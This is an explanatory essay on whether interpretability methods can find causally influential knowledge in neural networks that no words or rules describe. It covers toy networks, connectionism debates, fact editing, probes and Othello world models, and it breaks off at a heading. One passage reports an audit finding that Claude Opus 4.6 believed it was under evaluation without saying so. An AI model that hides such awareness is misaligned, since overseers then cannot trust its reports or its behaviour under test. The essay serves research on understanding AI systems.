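# Whether interpretability methods can recover causally influential knowledge without symbolic description

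## What would causally influential knowledge without a symbolic description be?

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by an automatic training process rather than by a programmer. Anyone with the weights can recompute every intermediate number exactly, and can change any of them mid-run to see what happens, but the weights don't come with an explanation of what the numbers are for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls interpretability a "strange science" because researchers know all of a network's arithmetic and still have to study it by experiment.

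Interpretability researchers mostly describe what they find in words, rules or formulas. For example, they might report that one part of a model tracks the subject of a sentence and another responds to harmful requests. This works only where the description fits what the network has learned, which is not guaranteed. A network could in principle contain a state that shapes its behaviour but that no words, rule or formula can capture. It is hard to discuss or test whether current methods could find such a state until "contain", "shape" and "capture" are precisely defined.

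### Layers, activations and directions

A network processes an input in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) denotes the input by a⁽⁰⁾ and the computation at layer l by a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾); the last list is the output. An activation is the list at any one layer, and each entry belongs to one neuron, or unit. In a large language model, the list has thousands of entries. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to translate activations into English because the raw numbers are opaque to human readers.

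An activation is also a point in a space with one axis for each neuron, and a direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. Directions matter because a network doesn't have to keep each property in its own neuron. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) draws the standard contrast between local representations, where one unit stands for one thing, and distributed representations, where a pattern of activity across many units stands for a thing and each unit takes part in the patterns for many others. It also notes that a local unit gives the theorist something to name. A pattern has no obvious place to attach a name, and this accounts for some of the suspicion that networks contain knowledge that can't be described.

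### A network with two hidden units

The smallest useful example has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them 0 or 1. Between input and output sits one hidden layer with two units:

h1 = x1 + x2

h2 = x1 − x2

output = (h1 + h2)/2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The output always equals x1, because x2 enters one unit with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign, so its contributions cancel. Neither unit alone determines x1, since x1 can be 0 or 1 when h1 is 1, and also when h2 is 0. Someone inspecting the units one at a time would find no unit for x1 and might conclude that the network does not represent it, even though the direction that weights both units by one half recovers it exactly.

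The activation also contains the other input, x2, which equals half of h1 minus half of h2 on every row. A probe (a small model trained to predict a property from activations) would therefore score 100 per cent on x2. This makes x2 *decodable*, meaning that the information is in the activation whether or not the network uses it. To find out whether the network uses it, an experimenter has to intervene by changing the activation during a run and observing the output. There are three main ways to do this.

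*Steering* adds a vector to the hidden layer. Adding (1, 1) raises the output by (1 + 1)/2 = 1, whatever the input. Adding (1, −1), the same change that switching x2 from 0 to 1 would make, changes the output by (1 − 1)/2 = 0. An internal state is *causally influential* when changing it, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. The state along (1, 1) is therefore causally influential and the state along (1, −1) is not, even though x2 is as decodable as x1.

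*Ablation* removes part of the activation. Removing the part that lies along (1, 1) makes the output 0 on all four inputs, while removing the part along (1, −1) leaves the output unchanged. Ablating a whole neuron gives a result that is harder to interpret. Setting h1 to zero makes the output (x1 − x2)/2, which depends on x2, although the intact network's output never does. The damaged network really does depend on x2, but the experimenter created that dependence by removing h1, which normally cancels the x2 term.

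*Patching* replaces part of the activation with its value from a run on a different input. If we run the network on (0, 1) but take h2 from a run on (1, 0), the hidden layer becomes (1, 1) and the output flips from 0 to 1. Taking h1 instead changes nothing, since h1 is 1 in both runs. This suggests that h2 represents x1, but patching from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) suggests that h1 does, because there h1 flips the output and h2 changes nothing. Only a patch along the direction (1, 1) makes the output follow the other run's x1 for every pair of inputs.

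Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, analyze a network similar to this one. Its two hidden units mix the inputs by a rotation of 20 degrees, and its output is positive only when both inputs are 1. The obvious algorithm for the task stores the two inputs separately and checks that both are true. The network does not follow this algorithm if each hidden unit is treated as holding one input. When the first unit's value from (1, 1) is patched into a run on (0, 1), the algorithm holds two trues and answers true, but the network's output is about −0.26, which counts as false. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees removes the mismatch for this patch and all the others. Geiger and colleagues call the negative result spurious because the choice to look along the neuron axes was arbitrary.

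Real models mix concepts less thoroughly than the toy network, where both units do so by construction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a language model's neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The toy network is useful for fixing definitions but provides little evidence of how common such mixing is.

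In real models, too, information can be decodable without being influential. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal. Suppose the activations at some layer predict whether a language model will refuse a request. Refusal is then decodable at that layer, but this doesn't show that the activations influence it, because an earlier layer might encode some other property that causes both. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that is evidence of influence, at least under the conditions of the test. It does not show that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism.

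"Knowledge" is also meant in a thin sense here, which doesn't require belief, awareness or justification. A state counts as knowledge if it passes three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents a property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow these tests from Jacqueline Harding. First, the pattern carries information about the property. Second, the network uses that information, so removing it makes performance worse. Third, the pattern can misrepresent, so adding the information during a run on an input that lacks the property predictably makes the network treat the input as having it. The toy's x1 passes, since adding (1, 1) during a run on (0, 0) produces the output that belongs to x1 = 1. The toy's x2 fails the second test because the network carries information about it but doesn't use it.

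### Are the weights not already a description?

A symbolic description is a statement in words, rules, a program or a formula that is much shorter than the list of weights and whose terms each have a stated meaning. "Return x1" is a symbolic description of the toy network. So the toy network, although distributed, is not an example of knowledge without a symbolic description.

A network is a program whose weights are numerals, numerals are symbols, and someone could print out the whole computation. One could therefore object that no knowledge in a network lacks a symbolic description. Every network has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a "straightforward explanation", the full trace of its computation on a given input. This trace amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but they set it aside because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

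The objection also relies on an ambiguity in the word "symbol" that Chalmers (1992) had already identified in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*. The word can mean a computational token, which is any item that a program manipulates, such as a 0 or a 1 on the tape of a Turing machine. More often it means a token that also represents something, as ELEPHANT does in an old-fashioned AI program about a circus. Weights and unit values are symbols in the first sense. In a distributed network they do not individually represent anything, because the network computes with single units but represents things through whole patterns.

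One could object that ELEPHANT is also just a string of bits inside the machine, so ordinary programs have the same gap between computing and representing. Chalmers answers that the bits of ELEPHANT always move together and that any other string would work as well. In a distributed pattern, each unit has its own causal role, and swapping the pattern for elephants with the pattern for dogs would break the network. But he adds that if a higher-level symbolic account captures the computation, the lower-level activity is mere implementation. By that standard, the toy network is symbolic.

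The objection still leaves a question about descriptions that are both short and meaningful. Shortness alone is not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is smaller than the original but probably doesn't help anyone understand it. There is also no agreed ratio at which a description becomes short. That depends on how much error the reader will tolerate, a point they take from Dmitry Vaintrob, who holds that interpreting a network only makes sense at a given scale of precision. A rule that is right on 95 per cent of inputs may fit on one line, while describing the other 5 per cent may take a book. Anyone who claims that a network has no short description therefore needs to state how much error they would tolerate.

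### Right outputs, wrong steps

A description of a network can be short and meaningful but still false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, the degree to which a description yields the same outputs as the network, from *explanatory faithfulness*, which is how closely the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match those the network computes over some range of inputs.

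Suppose the task is to say whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s. A left-hand mechanism compares the first two bits (1 if they differ, 0 if they agree), then compares the result with the third. A right-hand mechanism compares the last two bits, then compares the result with the first. The mechanisms agree on all eight inputs, so a description of either one predicts the behaviour of both perfectly, even though its steps are right for only one. A single patch can distinguish them. It replaces the result of the first comparison in a run on 000 with the value from a run on 100. In the left-hand mechanism, that value changes from 0 to 1, and so does the output. In the right-hand mechanism, the first comparison is between two 0s in both runs, so the output stays at 0.

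A rotation made the obvious algorithm fit Geiger and colleagues' network, but nothing similar will reconcile the two mechanisms here, because they work differently. After its first comparison, the left-hand mechanism retains only bit three and whether bits one and two differ, and no relabelling can extract bit one from that.

A compact rule that predicts everything a network does describes its behaviour, but the internal states that produce the behaviour may still have no symbolic description. A match between the rule's outputs and the network's is therefore weak evidence about whether the network's knowledge has such a description.

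### Three senses of "no description"

People who call some piece of a network's knowledge indescribable may mean that the model cannot state it (it is not *verbalizable*), that people have no word for it (it is *unnamed*), or that nothing much shorter than the network captures it (it is *incompressible*). Writers switch between these meanings, but each can apply without the other two.

The toy network cannot verbalize anything because it only outputs a number, but what it knows still has a name, x1, and a two-word description. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a more interesting case, a set of reportable internal patterns in the company's model Claude called the "J-space". When Anthropic prevented Claude from using the J-space, the model lost its higher-order cognitive functions but still interacted normally. The company concludes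 that the J-space plays no part in fluent speech, correct grammar or the recall of simple facts. The mechanism that makes Claude's verbs agree with their subjects therefore seems to lie outside the patterns the model can report. Grammarians can still name agreement and give a short rule for it. Claude can recite that rule too, but repeating what grammar books teach is different from reporting the internal state that determined the verb.

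Knowledge that a model doesn't state is also different from knowledge it can't state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model took itself to be under evaluation but didn't mention it. This knowledge was *unverbalized*, but the finding leaves open whether the model could have put it into words if asked.

Knowledge may merely lack a name. Suppose a model sorts building blocks into two groups: those that are either red and round or blue and square, and all the rest. English has no word for the first group, but the rule fits easily on one line, and the model might output it if asked. Joshi and colleagues expect interpretability to find structure that requires new words, and this group would need only one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a harder case. They hold that some concepts that a machine has and people lack will become clear with effort, translation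 or a good explanation. They call the rest "alien concepts", which are causally relevant to the model's computation and effectively untranslatable into human terms. They give no argument about how many such concepts exist, or whether any do.

Incompressible knowledge can be thoroughly mundane. Suppose a language model has memorised the telephone numbers of 1,000 customers, each with seven digits drawn at random. It can recite any entry, and every entry consists of familiar words and digits. But no rule generates the list. Each number carries log₂(10⁷), or about 23.3 bits, so the numbers take up some 23,000 bits, and no coding scheme does better on average. If the part of the network that stores them has barely room for that much, nothing much shorter will capture what it knows. (A wastefully large network is another matter, since the list itself would then be the shorter description.)

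Rote memory of this kind does not extend to new cases, so the thousand stored numbers do not help with the next customer's number. Networks that do well on inputs they were not trained on must be using some regularity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate with compressibility. On that view, some shorter account of such a network's knowledge exists, but it may still be too long for a person to take in, or use terms that mean nothing to people.

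## Can a network know something that no rule or sentence states?

Philosophers argued about this question well before interpretability research existed. In the late 1980s, a movement called connectionism proposed networks of simple units as models of the human mind. The classical view, then dominant, treated thinking as manipulating sentence-like symbols according to rules. Those networks were tiny, but most of the arguments about them don't depend on size.

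### Below the level of concepts

The best-known statement of the connectionist position is Paul Smolensky's *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). The builder of a network decides what its input and output units stand for, but nobody assigns a meaning to the hidden units between them. Their behaviour depends on weights set by training, so there is no particular reason for a hidden unit to correspond to a concept such as *coffee*. Smolensky called this kind of processing subsymbolic. The nearest thing to a symbol for coffee is a pattern across many units, and that pattern changes with context. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) gives the example of "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", which are likely to produce different patterns for the word "coffee".

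If that is how networks work, rules stated in concepts can describe them only approximately. Ramsey, Stich and Garon report in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that Smolensky thought connectionist models relate to traditional ones roughly as quantum mechanics relates to classical mechanics. Newton's laws predict the path of a cannonball very well, although the particles in it obey different laws. Andy Clark explains in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) that, on Smolensky's view, a classical theory such as a grammar describes an idealised subset of what the network does, but the network does not embody the grammar, even tacitly. Clark contrasts this with a "rogue" model, in which one of two systems, or one aspect of a single system, does embody the theory.

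Smolensky allows that the network can be described exactly. He claims only that the exact description won't be in terms of concepts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, agreed that classical and connectionist systems both have states that represent things, but argued that only classical systems build their representations out of parts, as a sentence is built out of words. One of their arguments concerns systematicity, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In a symbolic system the two thoughts use the same parts in a different order, so a system that can think one can also think the other. Nothing about networks in general guarantees this, and they argued that a network that did guarantee it would simply be implementing a classical system.

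If they are right, any network that thinks as people do can be described in symbols at the next level up. But the argument starts from a fact about human thought, so it doesn't show the same for a network that judges skin lesions very well but has no systematic thoughts.

### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

Ramsey and colleagues thought that connectionism might threaten folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. They argued that folk psychology is committed to *propositional modularity*, the view that beliefs are separate states, that each has a meaning, and that each can cause behaviour or further beliefs independently of the others. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at a hotel and came back by train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train no longer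 runs. Either belief would be enough for him to reject the alibi. When he concludes that the butler is lying, we assume there is a fact about whether he reasoned from one belief, the other, or both.

They then trained a small network, Network A, for which they claimed there is no such fact. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It had to judge 16 propositions, ten true ("Dogs have fur", "Fish have gills") and six false ("Cats have fins"). The first eight input digits coded the animal and the last eight the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They stopped training once the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

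Each weight in Network A helps encode many propositions, and every answer depends on many weights. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition that dogs have fur played a part in a given answer. They also trained a Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but none of the differences could be identified as the new belief, whereas an entry added to a conventional database would be easy to find.

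Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the argument in four steps:

1. The network has no separate, identifiable part that represents any one proposition.
2. Therefore the representation of a particular proposition can't plausibly play a causal role in the network's computation.
3. Folk psychology holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles in particular episodes.
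4. Therefore, if networks of this sort are the best models of human cognition, folk psychology is false.

The conclusion is conditional, and Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether such networks are good models of people.

Network A's knowledge is easy to put into words, since sixteen sentences, each marked true or false, state everything in its training set. The list is behaviourally faithful to the network on those inputs. Ramsey and colleagues deny that it is explanatorily faithful, which would require one internal cause for each sentence.

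A different description also fits. The codes for the four properties of dogs and cats (fur, paws, fleas and legs) each contain at least four 1s, while the codes for the properties of fish contain two, or three for eggs. So a rule that uses no zoology can sort all 17 propositions. It counts a proposition about dogs or cats as true if the property code has four or more 1s, and a proposition about fish as true if the code has fewer. The rule also correctly predicts Network A's responses to two propositions it had not met in training, since the network accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales". We can't tell from the outputs whether the hidden units did anything like counting 1s. But a network without a separate state for each sentence could still have a short symbolic description, a rule that nobody would recognise as a set of beliefs.

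### Spread out and still separable

Egan rejects the step from 1 to 2. The step is valid only if a representation needs its own discrete part to have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for that.

Two stored answers can depend on the same weights, yet changing those weights may change only one of the answers. Suppose that an output is the weighted sum of two hidden units, that question P produces the hidden pattern (1, 1), and that question Q produces (1, −1). With weights (½, ½), the output is 1 for P and 0 for Q. Changing both weights, to (1, 0), leaves the output for P at 1 but changes the output for Q from 0 to 1.

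Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, attacked the same assumption, which they put in causal terms as the claim that if the nodes and connections that encode one representation are active, so is every other representation they encode. Egan describes their counterexample as a very simple network in which an experimenter can add or delete a single representation, even though that representation is distributed.

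A defender of the original argument can reply that nothing in such a network is both discrete and distributed. In the two-weight example, the weights serve both answers, and the part that can vary separately is a direction, the change (½, −½). This describes the example fairly but gives the argument little support, because folk psychology doesn't specify whether a belief is a unit or a direction. Egan makes a similar point with the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics even if the complicated chemical structure that realises it has no distinct role in biochemistry.

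Separate control has a limit, though. Network A's output unit has four incoming weights and a bias (a constant added to the sum), so an experimenter who changes only these can adjust at most five of those sums independently. Changes to earlier weights might separate more of the propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden discrete encoding might exist and that its discovery would "seriously undermine" their argument, but they put the burden of finding it on their critics.

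Some critics proposed that the belief that dogs have fur is the activation pattern on the four hidden units when the network receives that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answered that this pattern disappears with the input, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Other critics suggested that the belief is the network's standing disposition to produce the pattern. Dispositions do last, but Ramsey and colleagues replied that in Network A no disposition can be active while the others stay idle. The two-weight example is most useful here because it changes one lasting disposition and leaves the other alone. With that kind of control, researchers could test the question about Clouseau by deleting the fact about the hotel and checking whether the network still concludes that the butler is lying.

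### Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge

Martin Davies (1990) looked for something between an explicitly stored rule and behaviour that merely fits one. Such a notion is needed because different rules can fit the same behaviour, as with the two mechanisms for three bits. The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised this problem in 1970 against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Quine asked what makes one set of rules the real one if several sets describe what speakers do and speakers store none of them explicitly.

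Davies's answer has three parts, which Budding explains with a network that names the city, Paris or Berlin, where a landmark stands.

*Semantic description* requires the network's inputs and outputs to represent something. Here they are sentences about landmarks and names of cities, so they do.

The main condition is *causal systematicity*. It requires that when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism "operates as a causal common factor" for all of them, in Davies's words. For example, a network should use the same internal process to answer "Paris" to every prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is. A network that had memorised each prompt separately would give the same answers but fail the condition. Researchers can distinguish the two networks by intervening on them, because disturbing a shared mechanism changes the answers to all the Eiffel Tower prompts,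 while disturbing one memorised link changes only one answer.

*Syntactic structure* requires inputs that share a meaning to also share some physical property that can trigger the right mechanism. "Syntactic" does not refer to grammar here.

Davies thought that distributed networks fail the last of these. If the pattern for "coffee" varies with its context, inputs about coffee share no property that a mechanism could respond to, so there is no causal systematicity and no tacit knowledge.

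Budding replies that he asked for too much. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar embeddings. This similarity can stand in for an identical shared property. The reply could be stronger for repeated words, since the first layer of a standard language model gives "coffee" the same embedding in every sentence, and context only enters afterwards. It is weaker for paraphrases that share no words. Two inputs can start with similar embeddings and still be processed differently, so similarity alone doesn't establish a common mechanism. Budding grants that it is hard to confirm directly that the pathways are the same, and relies on interventions to make the case.

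### The evidence from edited facts

In the main experiment, Kevin Meng and colleagues changed individual facts in language models by altering their weights. They treated part of one middle layer as a store that takes in a vector representing a subject (the key) and returns a vector with information about it (the value). To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they computed a new value for the key "Eiffel Tower" and changed the weights so that the layer would return it.

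The mathematics is the two-weight example on a larger scale. If W is the layer's table of weights, k the key and v* the new value, the simplest version of the edit is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new weights return v* for k. They return the same output as before for any key at right angles to k, and for a key that overlaps with k, the output shifts in proportion to the overlap. The actual method adjusts the correction to limit this spillover. Such an edit can alter many weights and still change essentially one fact.

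The edits mostly worked this way in the experiment. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to a new location, the model gave answers consistent with that location even when the researchers rephrased the question, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that the edited component is a causal common factor in Davies's sense, and therefore that some language models have tacit knowledge.

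It also counts against Ramsey and colleagues, who expected the difference made by one added proposition to be too scattered to recognize. But it falls short of the discrete encoding that they challenged critics to find. Budding reports a follow-up by Peter Hase and colleagues, who found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be. If a fact can be overwritten almost anywhere, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored it. The edits also sometimes failed to carry over to a rephrased question and sometimes disrupted other facts. The model that Budding discusses, GPT-J, is also an early one.

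The experiment has a more basic limitation as evidence about knowledge without a description. The researchers began with a sentence, computed the edit from it and checked the result against paraphrases of it, so whatever they found is knowledge that a sentence states.

Much interpretability work has the same starting point. Before Budding, Nardi Lam's *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge* (2022) argued that explaining a network by a rule amounts to claiming that the network tacitly knows the rule. Budding credits Lam with making tacit knowledge a target for research on explaining AI, but notes that Lam didn't show that networks can have any. David Chalmers is more ambitious in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wants researchers to interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs and desires, and ideally to build a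 "thought log" that records a system's attitudes over time. Such a log would not record a state that shaped behaviour without having a proposition as its content.

### States that no proposition fits

On Budding's reading of Davies's account, an internal state can be knowledge even if it has no semantic description. Davies's condition of semantic description applies to the inputs and outputs. The common factors in between may have a semantic description, but they don't need one. Budding also defines a strong kind of tacit knowledge, in which the structures exist and guide behaviour but no semantic description fits them even in principle. Budding adds that what counts as describable depends partly on the describer's concepts, and that whether anyone can identify such structures is an empirical question.

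Davies's account does exclude some cases, however, because a mechanism is causally systematic only relative to a pattern in the meanings of its inputs and outputs. Suppose an internal state of a medical network handles all and only the scans that show a certain disease. Even if nobody could describe the state itself, it could still support tacit knowledge, because we can say what it is for. But if the state responds to a collection of scans with nothing in common that anyone could specify, there is no pattern to judge it against, and the account gives no grounds for calling it knowledge, however strongly it affects the diagnosis.

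Other views are more permissive. A fluent typist may be unable to draw the layout of a keyboard, and many philosophers would say that the typist has know-how, which doesn't consist in knowing any proposition. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* makes a related distinction between representations that aim at truth and rules or instructions that a system is supposed to follow to reach a useful state. If know-how counts, the unclassifiable state in the medical network could be knowledge simply because the network diagnoses better with it. But then it is unclear what it would mean for the state to be *wrong*, since even when the network fails at its task, there is no property that the state wrongly attributes to the scan.

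Another suggestion is that the state has nonconceptual content, meaning that it represents the world as being some way although its owner lacks the concepts to say how. For example, people see precise shades of green that they have no concept for, and they misperceive them in bad light. Such content can therefore be wrong, but it need not be indescribable, since a colour scientist can specify the shade. Likewise, as Budding notes, a speaker can tacitly know a rule of syntax without having the concepts to specify it, and linguists have those concepts. Nonconceptual content would explain why a model couldn't verbalise what it knows, but not whether somebody else could.

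These views differ over what a researcher has to find, not over what result any given intervention will produce. On Davies's account, the researcher must specify a pattern and then show that one mechanism is responsible for it. A defender of know-how can start from a state that matters to performance without ever specifying a pattern, but needs some other way to tell a skill from a disturbance, because adding a large random vector to an activation also changes a network's output, and that vector would not count as knowledge.

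## Do probes and feature attribution find what a network uses, or only what people can name?

A probe tests whether an activation contains a property that the researcher chose in advance. Because the researcher has to describe the property first, probing could miss knowledge that has no description. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its share of the output. It could also miss such knowledge, because it doesn't supply a description.

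### A probe can find only what its labels describe

The commonest kind of probe is linear. For the word at position i, it takes the network's activation hᵢ and computes

ŷᵢ = softmax(A hᵢ + b)

Here A is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts A and b until the predictions match a set of labels, without changing the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) used 45 parts of speech as labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Each row of A is a direction in the activation space for one label, so a successful probe also gives the researcher a direction to intervene on.

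Researchers must choose labels and apply them to thousands of examples before they can train a probe. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this approach concept-based, meaning that researchers propose concepts the network might use and then look for components that match. They contrast it with reverse engineering, where researchers first split the network into parts and then ask what each part does. They consider reverse engineering necessary because networks may rely on concepts that people don't have.

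Labels can be less informative than a concept, though. If a hospital labelled scans only by whether the patient fell ill within five years, a probe might find a direction that predicts illness, but nobody would yet know what that direction represents.

### Has the probe read the answer or learned it?

A probe is itself a trained model, so high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang measured this with control tasks. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

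They ran the test on activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task, and it could also memorise most of a meaningless one. Selectivity can change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but linear probes were more selective on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0).

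Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.5 per cent on random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The activations encode which word is present, and a random label depends only on the word, so some of the success may come from the network.

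Another comparison keeps the probe and the labels and replaces the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper argues that interpretability researchers make similar mistakes, and recommends running every method on copies of the network with random weights. If B random copies yield scores of their own, the p-value is

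p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

The paper first applied the test to BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with probes that predicted whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the copies. In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in a small model, Pythia-160m. The embeddings that enter the first layer already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation, and about 38 per cent remained after they had passed through random layers. Much of the information a probe reads is therefore already in the embeddings and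 persists through the layers. The trained network still ended up clearly ahead of the random ones on this task. The film-review results gave little evidence that BERT had computed information about sentiment, but they don't show that BERT lacks it.

### Deleting what the probe found

A probe that passes all these checks can still find information that the network ignores, like the toy network's x2. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting what a probe finds. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the part of every activation that lay along the probe's directions. For a single direction w, this step is

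h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They passed the resulting activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. For comparison, they also removed an equal number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction, intact (%) | After random removal (%) | After removing the property (%) |
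|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

Parts of speech give the clearest positive result, because removing information about them did far more damage than removing 264 random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves almost nothing. Phrase starts were easy to decode, but removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a probe decoded a property and how much that property mattered, although six is a small number for estimating a correlation.

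The result for phrases also depended on the test conditions. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, but the table covers runs in which the input included the word it had to predict. When that word was hidden, removing information about phrase starts lowered performance by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

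When a deletion has no effect, the network may still have used the information in an earlier layer, or it may use a nonlinear trace that linear deletion leaves behind. It may also have a backup copy of the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a system that copies its input into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Deleting either node alone doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to produce it.

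### The Othello board and the wrong labels

Probing has had one of its best successes with Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any line of the opponent's discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

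Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the error of about 27 per cent when they were trained on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. They concluded that the network represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

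They tested whether the network used this representation by adjusting its activations until the probe decoded a board with one square changed. Then they compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors per position fell from 2.68 without the adjustment to 0.12 with it. They also tried boards that no legal game can reach, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards never occurred in training, so the network can't have memorised its responses to them.

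In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Linear probe accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine", meaning it belongs to the player about to move, and −1 if it is "yours". Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. If the network stores m along one direction and t along another, a linear probe can read either of them but can't multiply them. A representation that is linear for "mine" therefore looks nonlinear to a researcher who probes for "black".

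The new directions could also be used to control the network's play. Adding the "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations flipped a disc and reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same result as the earlier, more elaborate method. Adding the "empty" vector erased a disc and left 0.02 errors. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since reported evidence of a learned board in seven different language models.

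As this history shows, a linear probe can fail because researchers chose the wrong labels, so its failure is weak evidence that a state has no simple description. But Othello is an easy case, because the researchers knew the rules and had only a few natural ways to label a disc. They have no comparable shortlist for what a network might have found in a medical scan.

Late in the game, the network often determined the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could recover the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect it also has a second, simpler mechanism for positions with few empty squares. Changing the board representation still changed the network's moves at that stage, with an average of 0.11 errors. A description can therefore pass a causal test and still omit another mechanism for the same task.

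### Use without decoding

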